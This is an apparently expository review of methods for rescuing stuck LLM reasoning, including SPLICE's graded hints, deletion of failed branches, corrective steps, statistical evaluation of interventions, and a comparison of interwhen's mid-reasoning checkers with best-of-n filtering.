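### Up the hint ladder

Suppose that the task is to find every prime *p* for which *p*² + 2 is also prime. (A real demonstrator would need no help with this.) The reference solution has three steps:

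- The prime 3 works, because 3² + 2 = 11.
- For every other prime, *p*² + 2 is a multiple of 3.
- That multiple is larger than 3, so it can't be prime.

The demonstrator tests the primes below 50, finds that only 3 works and presents this as the answer. The tutor rejects the solution, because testing cases isn't a proof, but marks one step as correct. The previous best was zero correct steps, so this is progress and the level stays at 0. If the demonstrator responds to the hint by testing more primes, the count stays at one and the level rises to 1. The level rises again with each further stall.

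| Level | What the hint may contain | Sample hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The next goal | "Next I need to prove that no prime except 3 works." |
| 1 | The specific claim to establish | "I should show that *p*² + 2 is a multiple of 3 for every other prime." |
| 2 | A method for proving the claim | "I should look at the remainder when *p* is divided by 3, and square it." |
| 3 | An outline of the whole argument | "The remainder is 1 or 2. I should show that *p*² leaves 1 either way, conclude that 3 divides *p*² + 2, and check that *p*² + 2 is larger than 3." |
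| 4 | The missing step, worked out in full | "If *p* = 3*k* + 1, then *p*² + 2 = 3(3*k*² + 2*k* + 1). If *p* = 3*k* + 2, then *p*² + 2 = 3(3*k*² + 4*k* + 2)." |

Even at level 4, the demonstrator has to finish the proof itself. If it had proved the second step after the level 2 hint but made a mistake in the third, the count would have risen to two, and the next hint would have been a level 1 hint about the third step.

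More help doesn't always work better, though the ladder is built on the assumption that it does. *Hint Tuning* (2026) used increasingly long parts of a reasoning trace as hints. For 68% to 75% of the problems, success didn't rise steadily with hint length, and a longer hint could fail where a shorter one had worked. SPLICE's levels become more explicit about one step instead of adding more steps, so they may avoid this problem, but Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test the levels separately.

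### Getting the demonstrator to use the hint

In the group's early runs, the demonstrator often ended its reasoning as soon as it resumed, or began with a word like "Wait" and returned to its old approach. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues had seen models reject even complete solutions. SPLICE uses three measures to counter these behaviors.

One is the rewriting in step 6, which uses phrases from the demonstrator's traces. The tutor may change the wording but not add any mathematics.

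Another is a fixed structure for the opening. Every hint begins by refusing to conclude, then names something to verify and asks two to five questions about the errors and the next step. (At level 4, an instruction to check the supplied derivation replaces the questions.) In the invented example, a level 1 hint might begin like this:

> I can't write this up yet, because I've only tested primes below 50. Let me recheck two of the failures, 5² + 2 = 27 and 7² + 2 = 51. Which number divides both? Does it divide *p*² + 2 for every prime except 3?

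Finally, for the first 200 tokens after the hint, the program blocks the end-of-thinking marker and eleven pivot words: "wait", "but", "however", "alternatively", "actually", "hold", "maybe", "instead", "no", "oops" and "ah". The demonstrator therefore has to write something else before it can change course.

Mahdavi and colleagues report that these measures made the demonstrator use hints more often, but they give no rates, so it isn't clear which measure matters most. Blocking the pivot words is the riskiest of the three to copy. Kou and colleagues found that "wait" is more common after errors, so the block also suppresses a word the model might use to correct course after a bad hint. That tradeoff is reasonable when the tutor has the correct solution, but not when the hint is a guess.

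### Why the failed text is deleted

SPLICE deletes the mistake instead of leaving it in the trace and adding a correction, so that the student learns from one coherent solution and doesn't learn to make a mistake and then fix it. But the cut keeps everything up to the *last* constructive paragraph, so an error before that paragraph can survive.

There is also evidence that failed attempts left in a trace harm the reasoning that follows. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) used traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B had reached wrong answers to American competition problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked where each abandoned line of reasoning began. The models then continued each of three versions of the trace eight times. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

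| Model and branch | Failed branch kept | Failed branch deleted | Short summary in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the branch helped in every case, but the results probably exaggerate the benefit because all the traces were known to have failed. Keeping more of a failed trace makes it more likely that the fatal error stays in, so deleting almost any final stretch would tend to raise the success rate. A control that cut the same amount of text at random would show how much of the gain comes specifically from removing the failed branch.

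The comparison with summaries is fairer because both versions keep the same earlier text. Adding a summary of the failure lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 points. This is surprising, since a model with no record of a failed approach might try it again. Some systems keep such a record anyway. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) rolls back to an earlier step and inserts a note with the reason for the failure and the steps where the failed branch began and ended. Its model learns from synthetic examples how to continue after a note. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives AI agents a tool that returns them to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. SPLICE's questions also reflect what went wrong, since the tutor bases them on the errors it found.

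### Cutting back without a hint

Feng and colleagues' models could already solve many of the problems they were given, but going back to an earlier point isn't enough on problems that a model almost never solves. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 334 olympiad-level problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is also SPLICE's student model, had failed in all 128 attempts. The same model compared each failed trace with a reference solution, found the first error and wrote a single corrective step. It then continued from several starting points.

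| Starting point | Correct attempts (%) | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.10 | 40 |
| The trace up to the first error | 0.07 | 31 |
| The same, with the original wrong step | 0.07 | 29 |
| The same, with a corrective step | 1.56 | 80 |
| The same, with a corrective step written without the reference solution | 0.17 | 47 |

Cutting back to the first error achieved nothing by itself, while adding the corrective step made success about 20 times as common. Most of that gain disappeared when the model had to write the step without the reference solution. (The paper gives 32 attempts per problem, but 0.07% of 10,688 attempts would be only 8 successes, too few to solve 31 problems. Some rows must be based on more attempts, so the last column may not be a fair comparison.)

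One correction often isn't enough either. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure on 100 wrong solutions from Qwen3-1.7B. A stronger model with access to the reference solution replaced the first error with a correct step, and the small model continued from there. If the answer was still wrong, the stronger model looked for an error in the new text. The small model had reached the right answer in 51 cases after one repair, 85 after two and 95 after three. Each repair also gave it another attempt, so some of these successes might have come from resampling alone.

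### What the loop produced

Mahdavi and colleagues ran SPLICE on 2,500 problems from AIME and olympiad-style proof competitions, and it produced accepted traces for 2,130. The demonstrator solved 768 of these without help. The other 1,362 traces contain at least one hint, so the loop succeeded on 79% of the 1,732 problems where the demonstrator's first solution failed. On the remaining 370, the loop ran out of iterations at the highest hint level, and the demonstrator ignored or contradicted every hint.

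The rescue rate combines the effects of the cut, the hints and the extra attempts. The group didn't run the loop without hints, so it is unknown how many problems the demonstrator would have solved just by trying again.

A passing verdict also didn't guarantee a good training example. The records showed three defects among the accepted traces:

- In 98 traces, a step that shortens very long reasoning had damaged the text.
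- In 18, reasoning had leaked into the final solution.
- In 238, the hints had reached level 4 without any verified progress.

The last group is the most relevant to designing a hint ladder. Its traces eventually passed, but they contain long stretches in which the demonstrator received the strongest hints and made no progress. A student could learn to imitate those stretches.

### What the student learned

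The group fine-tuned the student separately on five datasets. It then tested the student without a tutor or hints on 90 AIME problems and 45 proof problems, with 32 attempts at each proof. Three judge models scored the proofs from 0 to 7, and their combined scores correlated at 0.80 with human grades.

| Training data | Traces | AIME accuracy (%) | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring at least 6, out of 1,440 |
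|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited traces | 2,500 | 60.6 | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unaided successes only | 768 | 59.9 | 1.04 | 29 |
| All SPLICE traces | 2,130 | 61.5 | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE, damaged and leaked traces removed | 2,009 | 64.4 | 1.15 | 41 |
| SPLICE, excessive hinting also removed | 1,790 | 64.2 | 1.14 | 45 |

The fourth row is the group's main version. Its filter also removed ten traces that answered the wrong problem. Compared with training on unedited traces, training on it raised the student's AIME accuracy by almost 4 points (95% interval 1.0 to 6.9) and doubled the number of nearly complete proofs, though two thirds of the student's proof attempts still scored below 1. Removing the traces with excessive hinting barely changed these scores, but the student then ended its reasoning on its own in 927 of the 1,440 proof attempts, up from 820.

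#### What else could explain the gains

Dataset size can't explain the advantage over unedited traces, because the SPLICE datasets are smaller. The comparison with unaided successes is much less convincing. That dataset has fewer than half as many traces, all from problems that the demonstrator solved at its first attempt. Mahdavi and colleagues write that it can't be enlarged, but the demonstrator had only one unaided attempt at each problem. Further attempts would probably have produced more successes, including some on harder problems. The difference in mean proof score is also uncertain, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.23.

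The tutor's knowledge is another possible explanation. The reference solutions shaped the SPLICE traces but not the unedited ones, so the student may have benefited from extra mathematical information as well as from better reasoning. The *InT* experiments suggest that information alone isn't enough. The same 4B model averaged 20.8% on five sets of problems when it was fine-tuned on reference solutions before reinforcement learning, compared with 28.3% for reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning instead on the model's own traces up to the first error, plus the corrective step, raised the average to 33.7%.

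A model can also reach correct answers by copying conclusions that it can't justify. When Shen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the full reference solutions to AIME 2024, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 99.2%, but it was only 75.8% after excluding answers that relied on an unproved conclusion from the reference. SPLICE limits this copying because the demonstrator receives only the hints and the tutor is supposed to reject solutions with gaps. However, a level 4 hint supplies a whole step, which the demonstrator may copy without being able to justify it.

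Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the main tutor and one of the three proof judges, so it may have favoured reasoning that its own hints had influenced. Any such bias can't have affected the AIME scores, which depend only on the final answer. The group also trained the student only once on each dataset, and the published intervals don't cover the variation between training runs.

The student received no hints during the tests, so its scores measure what it learned from repaired traces and are weak evidence of how well a hint rescues a stuck model. The rescue rate is more direct evidence. The student began to write hint-like passages of its own, which appeared in 30.5% of its proof attempts, and its next words became less predictable just after them. On the same problem, attempts with such a passage scored only 0.16 points higher than attempts without one. The group hasn't trained a student on the same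 traces without teaching it to reproduce the hint text, which it would need to do to find out whether the hints themselves caused the improvement.

### Without a reference solution

A developer with a new problem has no reference solution. An automatic check, such as a set of software tests, can replace the tutor's verdict, but it doesn't show where to cut. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small network to choose the cut. They cut failed traces at various paragraph breaks, and the network learned to prefer the breaks from which the model more often reached the right answer. In use, a second small network picks out attempts that are probably wrong. Their program then cuts each one back, closes the model's turn and adds "Resolve this concisely." as a new user message.

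Across four models and six mathematics tests, this raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3%. When the group instead inserted short phrases into the reasoning, including "Wait", "Try different way." and even "Turtle", the model did about as well as with no insertion. These phrases contained no information about the problem, and the group didn't block the end-of-thinking marker or pivot words after them, so the apparent conflict with SPLICE's use of the model's own voice may not be real.

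Much of the gain may also come from attempts that had run out of tokens. Without the method, Qwen3-4B scored 32.6% on AIME 2024 in this study, compared with 71.7% in Shen and colleagues' tests, so the token limit was probably cutting many attempts short. An instruction to be concise would help those attempts finish within the limit even if their reasoning had been going well.

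## Measuring whether an interruption helped

Many of the gains in the previous sections could have several causes, including extra attempts, a tight token limit and luck. To separate them, a developer has to run the model on the same questions with and without the intervention and see which answers change.

### Counting repaired and broken answers

The earlier formula for paused traces used rates. For a whole test, a developer can count the same gains and losses directly:

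change in accuracy = (wrong answers made right − right answers made wrong) ÷ number of questions

Total accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers were corrected and how many right ones were spoiled. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) took one model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and gave them to another model. When Llama 3.2 received Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Reitich swapped the models' roles, Mistral gained 263 right answers and lost 10.

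Many papers report only total scores. In a 2024 test by Huang and colleagues, which Reitich cites, GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after it reviewed its own answers. The review might have made 8 correct answers wrong and fixed none, or made 17 correct answers wrong and fixed all 9 that were originally wrong.

Interrupting a model that is usually right can lower its accuracy, even with a good detector. In this invented example, the detector flags 80% of the failing traces and 20% of the others. The inserted text corrects a quarter of the failing traces it is added to and causes a fifth of the good ones to fail.

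| Out of 1,000 questions | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Right without intervention | 900 | 400 |
| Failing traces flagged | 80 | 480 |
| Wrong answers made right | 20 | 120 |
| Good traces flagged | 180 | 80 |
| Right answers made wrong | 36 | 16 |
| Right with intervention | 884 | 504 |

The same system loses 1.6 points on the easy test and gains 10.4 on the hard one. Reitich calculates that when a model is right 75% of the time, an intervention has to correct wrong answers at three times the rate at which it breaks right ones to keep accuracy from falling. When the model is right 95% of the time, it has to correct them at 19 times the rate at which it breaks right ones.

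In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with agents, models that work through a task by taking actions. They trained a small critic to predict failure. Given one failing and one successful run, it would rate the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet when it interrupted MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, the success rate fell from 64% to 38% or less. None of the three agents improved on that test. On simulated household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed, the best version raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

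The group recommends a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. A developer would measure the share of failures that the intervention rescues and the share of successes that it disrupts, and use it only if

failure rate > disruption rate ÷ (rescue rate + disruption rate)

In the group's pilot on the household tasks, the rescue rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, above that threshold, so the rule correctly predicted a gain. But the disruption rate was a rough estimate, because each run had only about five successes.

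Chance also inflates both rates. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 questions. If it attempts them all again, about 25 answers will change from wrong to right and about 25 from right to wrong. These changes cancel out in the total, but someone who looked only at the 25 corrections might credit them to an intervention that did nothing. Comparing two unaided runs shows how many changes to expect by chance.

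### A model of errors and recoveries

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs checks while a language model reasons and inserts feedback when a check fails. The paper uses a two-state model to analyse how false alarms and repairs add up over a long trace, which final answers don't show.

At each step, the trace is either sound or faulty. Without intervention, a sound trace goes wrong with probability *d*, and a faulty one recovers with probability *g*. (This *g* is a rate per step, unlike the rescue rate in the earlier formula.) Four more numbers describe the intervention:

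- *C* is the chance that the monitor catches a faulty trace.
- *F* is the chance that it flags a sound one.
- *R* is the chance that feedback repairs a faulty trace.
- *K* is the chance that a sound trace stays sound after a false alarm.

If the monitor doesn't flag the trace, the unaided rates apply. The chances of staying sound and of recovering are therefore

*stay* = (1 − *F*) × (1 − *d*) + *F* × *K*

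*recover* = *C* × *R* + (1 − *C*) × *g*

Over many steps, the share of sound traces approaches *recover* ÷ (1 − *stay* + *recover*). Without intervention, it approaches *g* ÷ (*d* + *g*). The intervention does at least as well in the long run exactly when

*g* ÷ *d* ≤ *recover* ÷ (1 − *stay*)

In other words, the rate of recovery divided by the rate of new errors has to be at least as high with the intervention as without it. The table compares two invented monitors, with *d* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.02, on traces that all start out sound.

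| | No intervention | Good monitor | Poor monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty traces caught (*C*) | – | 80% | 30% |
| Sound traces flagged (*F*) | – | 5% | 40% |
| Faulty traces repaired by feedback (*R*) | – | 50% | 10% |
| Sound traces that survive a false alarm (*K*) | – | 90% | 70% |
| *stay* | 0.95 | 0.9475 | 0.85 |
| *recover* | 0.02 | 0.404 | 0.044 |
| Sound after 1 step | 95.0% | 94.8% | 85.0% |
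| Sound after 2 steps | 90.4% | 91.9% | 72.9% |
| Sound after 10 steps | 63.1% | 88.5% | 31.6% |
| Sound in the long run | 28.6% | 88.5% | 22.7% |

The unaided ratio of recoveries to errors is 0.4. The good monitor raises it to 7.7, while the poor one lowers it to 0.29. Eliminating the poor monitor's false alarms would raise its long-run share to 46.8%, even though the monitor would still miss most faults. Catching every fault but keeping the false alarms would raise the share to 40%.

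A second theorem covers traces of any length. It guarantees that the intervention never lowers the share of sound traces at any step, provided that three things are true:

- Without intervention, a sound trace is at least as likely to stay sound as a faulty one is to recover.
- Feedback repairs a faulty trace at least as often as the trace would recover unaided.
- Either there are no false alarms, or a sound trace is at least as likely to stay sound after a false alarm as it would be without one.

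The good monitor fails the last condition because only 90% of sound traces stay sound after a false alarm, compared with 95% unaided. It does slightly worse than unaided reasoning after one step, but better from the second step on. Where false alarms are likely, Bhat and colleagues suggest milder feedback, such as "consider this suggestion if appropriate".

An impasse corresponds to a *g* close to zero. If *g* is exactly zero, every unaided trace eventually becomes faulty and stays that way, so the long-run condition always holds. This makes intervention look very attractive, but *R* is also constant in this model, however long the trace has been faulty. A real trace may become harder to repair as the language model builds on its mistake.

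The evidence for the model is limited. Bhat and colleagues estimated its rates for two rules in 114 simulated telecom support tasks. Compliance rose, as the model predicts, but it rose from 62% to 100%, and with those rates the model predicts at most about 75% at any step after the start.

A similar mathematical model has more support for whole answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, asked language models to answer the same questions in each of five rounds. They estimated the rates from one round, and the accuracy predicted from those rates closely matched the measured accuracy across eight language models and eight datasets. The language models saw only their latest answer in each round, whereas one in the middle of a trace sees everything it has written, so its chance of recovering may depend on much more than whether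 the latest step is sound.

### Noise in small tests

On a 30-question exam, each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model gets about half of the questions right, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30), or about 9 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 13 points, which is larger than most of the gains in this field.

Comparing answers to the same questions with and without the interruption helps, because questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong in both conditions no longer add noise. Yan and colleagues found that UPAIR corrected five of QwQ-32B's answers on AIME 2025 and broke none. If UPAIR had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error. The chance of all five going the same way would then be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. A sixth correction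 would have lowered it to 0.031.

Repeated attempts reduce the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of noise. The model may answer the same question differently each time, and a test contains only a sample of the possible questions. Averaging many attempts reduces only the first kind. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models at around 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if only their overall scores are compared. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated attempts as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

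*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 runs of nine models, with the largest on small tests such as AIME 2024. The 15-point figure may be a range rather than a standard deviation, since independent sampling on 30 questions can't produce one above about 9 points. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) divided 128 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem into 16 sets of eight, and scores still varied between sets with a standard deviation of about 2 to 6 points. That range seems to cover both average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once.

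Ten attempts at each of 30 problems, however, are not 300 independent tests, because the same few problems may account for the whole gain. *KACE* (2026) accounts for this by averaging the attempts at each problem and then comparing the 30 averages. Its method had the highest accuracy on AIME 2025, but the paper does not claim that this result is statistically significant.

Suppose an intervention corrects 6% of all answers and turns 2% from right to wrong, for a gain of 4 points. With one attempt per question, a developer would need roughly 385 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual significance level. MATH-500 is large enough, but a single AIME exam is far too small.

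### The controls a fair trial needs

A significant gain over no intervention still doesn't show what caused it. A fair trial needs several further controls:

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The same trigger with neutral text | The pause or the cut helped, whatever the text said |
| The same text at random times | The text would have helped at any moment |
| The same total number of tokens, including monitoring | The extra computation helped |
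| Repeated attempts in every condition | One condition had a lucky run |
| Settings fixed on other questions | The settings suit only the test questions |

For the first control, the neutral text should be about as long as the real insertion and be inserted after the same deletion. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a program deletes everything after a faulty step and inserts a sentence that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct", gives the unequal values of the equation's two sides, and tells the model to redo the step. A neutral version could be "Okay, the line above is complete. Let me go on to the next step." A third version could call the line wrong without giving the values, to test whether the warning alone is enough.

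Random insertions should match the real ones in number and position. When Vasudev and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on HotPotQA, it succeeded on 57% of tasks without intervention, 51% when the critic chose the moment, and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. The critic's timing therefore gained at most a couple of tasks in 100 over random timing. Success was 53% when interventions were allowed only after the fifth step, and the group traced nearly all the harm to the first two steps. If the random interventions come earlier than the real ones, the trigger may seem well timed only because it fires later.

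The token count should include everything the system generates or reads, including the inserted text, deleted reasoning, discarded continuations and the monitor's tokens. The unaided model should then get the same number of tokens, either through a longer limit or through more attempts. Tokens from a large monitor take more computation than tokens from a small reasoning model, so researchers should also report total computation or running time.

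Repeated attempts are most informative when they start from the same point. A program can copy the trace when the trigger fires, then sample several continuations for each condition: with the guidance, with the neutral text and with nothing added. Since the earlier reasoning is identical, any difference must come from the added text or from chance. This measures the effect only on traces where the trigger fired, so a developer still needs complete runs to find the effect on overall accuracy.

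Finally, the developer should choose the trigger's threshold and the wording on one set of questions and test them on another, because picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the benefit. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds on HotPotQA, and success ranged from 43% to 54% with no clear pattern. If eight settings had no effect and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would be expected to score about 7 points above their average.

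### Comparing traces at equal token limits

Many interventions make traces shorter, which can look like better reasoning even if the model has only stopped sooner. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) separate the two by cutting traces for the same question at the same number of tokens. If a trace has finished by then, they use its answer. Otherwise, they close the reasoning and take the option the model gives the highest probability. They tested prompt instructions and built-in effort settings, not inserted text, but the same method would work for interruptions.

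A prompt that asked Qwen3-14B to be concise and gave it a token limit shortened its reasoning by 12% to 17% on GPQA-Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro. At equal token limits, accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +2.0 points, with no consistent gain.

Another instruction, to reason concisely and reach a usable answer early, did better at first. With reasoning cut off at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%. Some of the gain came from more traces finishing in time, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs in which neither trace had finished. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was only 1 point, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +2.4. A trial that stopped at 512 tokens would not have shown this decline.

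The effort settings of OpenAI's gpt-oss models produced a larger gap. When a low- or medium-effort trace finished, its answer was 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the answer from a high-effort trace cut at the same length. At a fixed limit of 512 tokens, most of lower effort's advantage came from cases where only the lower-effort trace had finished. When neither had finished, the differences were small and mixed. High effort could still be more accurate when allowed to finish.

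Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting four results separately:

- How often the model finishes with the right answer before the deadline.
- How accurate its answer is if someone stops it at the deadline.
- How the two conditions compare when both traces are unfinished.
- How much probability the model gives to the correct answer.

Comparing unfinished traces needs care because the questions on which both traces are still running tend to be harder. To test an intervention meant to end an impasse, a developer should repeat all four measurements at several limits, including one long enough for nearly every trace to finish. If the gain disappears at the longest limit, the intervention probably saved time on problems the model would have solved anyway.

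## Interruption compared with filtering finished answers

A developer with computing power to spare can use it to repair one trace, or to run several complete attempts and filter them.

Filtering leaves each attempt alone, so it can't disturb reasoning that is going well. The attempts can run in parallel, so the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes. Filtering also benefits from variety among the attempts, because right answers all agree while wrong ones often differ. It is easier to tune because a developer can try a new filtering rule on stored attempts, whereas testing a new trigger or inserted text requires fresh runs. But filtering can only choose among answers the model has reached.

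Interruption can change which answers the model reaches. It can stop an error before the model generates thousands of tokens building on it, and block a harmful action before it happens. But it may also spoil sound reasoning.

A failed attempt is also a sign that the next one will fail. Suppose that a model solves 50% of attempts overall, but this average combines easy questions that it solves 90% of the time with an equal number of hard ones that it solves 10% of the time. Nine in ten failed attempts then come from hard questions. A new attempt at a question the model has just failed succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, not 50%. If finishing a stalled trace with a hint costs half as much as a new attempt, the hint has to rescue only 9% of stalled traces to produce as many right answers per token. (This assumes that a checker can recognise a right answer in either case.)

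### How interwhen works

The most detailed comparison of the two approaches comes from interwhen, the system from Microsoft Research and three universities whose two-state model appears in the previous section. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons normally. At regular intervals, such as after a certain number of line breaks, the program copies the trace so far, which the paper calls forking.
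2. In the copy, the program adds a short instruction to write out the current state in a fixed format, such as the moves made so far in a maze. The original trace continues in the meantime.
3. A checker, usually a short Python program or a logic solver, tests that state against the rules of the task.
4. If the state passes, the original trace carries on undisturbed. If the checker can confirm a complete solution, the program ends the reasoning early.
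5. If the state breaks a rule, the program deletes everything the original trace has added since the fork, inserts feedback that usually begins with "Wait", and lets the model resume.
6. The program allows five corrections. If the model breaks a rule again after that, the program returns "No solution" instead of an answer.

The rollback goes to the fork rather than to the error, so the wrong step, which SPLICE would have deleted, stays in the trace with the correction after it. The feedback is in the model's own voice for every puzzle, but for programming tasks the program sends it as a user message because the model followed it more reliably that way.

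Bhat and colleagues describe the final answers as sound, but only with respect to the checker, so a program that passes a compilation check can still do the wrong thing.

#### A worked maze

In this invented maze, S is the start, E is the exit and # is a wall. The task is to count the right turns in the path.

```
S . # .
# . . .
# # # E
```

Rows and columns count from 0, so S is at (0, 0) and E is at (2, 3). The only path goes right, down, right, right and down. In the fork, the model writes out its first three moves:

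> Step 1: right, from (0, 0) to (0, 1). No turn. Right turns so far: 0.
> Step 2: down, from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Right turn. Right turns so far: 1.
> Step 3: right, from (1, 1) to (1, 2). Right turn. Right turns so far: 2.

The third step is wrong. Someone walking down the page who then heads toward its right-hand side has turned left. By the time the checker finds this out, the original trace has reached E, counted one more right turn and settled on 3. The program deletes the text written since the fork and inserts the sentences in bold:

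> **Wait, I made an error at Step 3. Going from down to right is a left turn. Let me re-trace the path more carefully from the correct position.** So I have made only one right turn so far. The next move is also to the right, so I don't turn. Then I go down to reach E, which is a right turn. The answer is 2.

A filter that received only the answer 3 could not check the path. If the model usually confuses these turns, a majority vote would also return 3.

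### Accuracy and cost

The paper's main puzzle and programming results use Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model. The tests are:

- Game of 24, which asks for an expression that makes 24 from four given numbers.
- Maze, with questions about turns and positions.
- SpatialMap, with questions about where places lie relative to each other.
- ZebraLogic, which asks who lives in which house on the basis of clues, and its hardest subset, X-Large.
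- Verina, which asks for a program (Code) or a formal specification of one (Spec) in Lean, a language that can also check proofs.

In best-of-2 and best-of-4, a second copy of the model acts as a critic and picks an answer. In generate-then-test, the critic comments on a finished answer and the model revises it, up to four times. Tree of Thoughts builds a solution from short steps, scoring several candidates at each step and continuing from the best two.

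The table comes from the latest version of the paper. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed in brackets by the number of tokens used as a percentage of the number used in plain reasoning. The token counts for interwhen include forks, feedback and text the model had to write again.

| Test | Plain reasoning | interwhen | Generate-then-test | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
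| Game of 24 | 95.0 (100) | 97.2 (62) | 96.1 (116) | 97.4 (199) | 97.4 (400) | 95.0 (937) |
| Maze | 88.5 (100) | 97.7 (133) | 88.9 (120) | 88.5 (201) | 88.6 (399) | 90.3 (746) |
| SpatialMap | 74.7 (100) | 84.7 (153) | 73.9 (112) | 75.1 (201) | 74.9 (399) | 75.6 (673) |
| ZebraLogic | 95.5 (100) | 98.5 (109) | 98.5 (107) | 98.5 (201) | 99.3 (393) | 17.2 (861) |
| ZebraLogic X-Large | 79.2 (100) | 92.2 (103) | 92.7 (119) | 92.7 (203) | 96.8 (389) | 1.2 (880) |
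| Verina-Code | 56.1 (100) | 71.6 (134) | 53.4 (111) | 57.1 (202) | 56.6 (400) | 51.9 (1,682) |
| Verina-Spec | 25.4 (100) | 37.0 (127) | 25.9 (113) | 27.0 (203) | 27.0 (400) | 29.6 (1,825) |

interwhen had the highest accuracy on Maze, SpatialMap and both Verina tests. On Game of 24, it was 0.2 points behind best-of-2 but used less than a third as many tokens. It even used fewer than plain reasoning, because the checker can tell when an expression is correct and end the trace there.

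The very low Tree of Thoughts scores on ZebraLogic may be weak evidence about the method in general. The search could go only eight steps deep, which is probably too few to fill in a large grid.

### Whether the filters had equally good checkers

The comparison is uneven on most of these tests because interwhen used exact rules and logic solvers, while the filters relied on a language model's judgment. ZebraLogic seems to be an exception. Best-of-2 and generate-then-test scored 70.3% and 72.9% on X-Large in an earlier version of the paper, but both scored 92.7% in the latest one. The new scores closely match those from a separate test that used interwhen's own checkers, so the filters probably had the exact checker in these two rows. interwhen is no more accurate than the filters in either row.

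In two other sets of results, filtering has better information to work with. The earlier version includes a perfect best-of-4, which counts a question as solved if any of the four attempts is right. The latest version includes a form of generate-then-test that makes up to four fresh attempts, stopping when one passes interwhen's checkers. The latest version also tests interwhen combined with the same kind of restarts. The table again gives accuracy and relative token use.

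| Test | Perfect best-of-4 (earlier version) | interwhen (earlier version) | Fresh attempts, same checkers (latest version) | interwhen with restarts (latest version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 99.5 (400) | 97.2 (62) | 99.5 (106) | 99.5 (69) |
| Maze | 91.2 (399) | 98.6 (133) | 88.8 (100) | 97.9 (133) |
| SpatialMap | 81.6 (399) | 87.5 (153) | 74.8 (100) | 85.3 (154) |
| ZebraLogic | 99.5 (413) | 97.9 (106) | 99.5 (109) | 99.9 (112) |
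| ZebraLogic X-Large | 97.4 (406) | 89.6 (103) | 97.4 (145) | 99.5 (117) |
| Verina-Code | 74.6 (400) | 71.6 (134) | 64.0 (216) | 76.5 (226) |
| Verina-Spec | 41.8 (400) | 37.0 (127) | 33.3 (270) | 42.3 (279) |

On Game of 24 and ZebraLogic, the checker can determine whether a finished answer is correct. Retrying from scratch when it rejected an answer matched the accuracy of best-of-4 with perfect selection, using a fraction of the compute, because most questions needed only one attempt. Adding interruptions raised accuracy by at most 2.1 points. A developer who can check final answers exactly should therefore try simple retries before building anything more complicated.

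On Maze and SpatialMap, intermediate checks can test moves and claims that a check of the final answer can't, because the final answer is a single letter. Fresh attempts used 100% of the usual tokens, which means that the checkers rejected almost no finished answers, so the baseline did almost no filtering even though it had the same checkers. A fairer filter would ask the model to write out its path after each attempt, check the path, and start again if it failed. interwhen itself makes such a request both during the reasoning and after it ends.

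The perfect best-of-4 is stronger evidence because it selects attempts using the correct answers and still solved only 91.2% of the mazes. If the four attempts had been independent, at least one would have been right on nearly every maze. But the model tended to fail the same mazes repeatedly, and no filter can select a correct answer when all four attempts are wrong.

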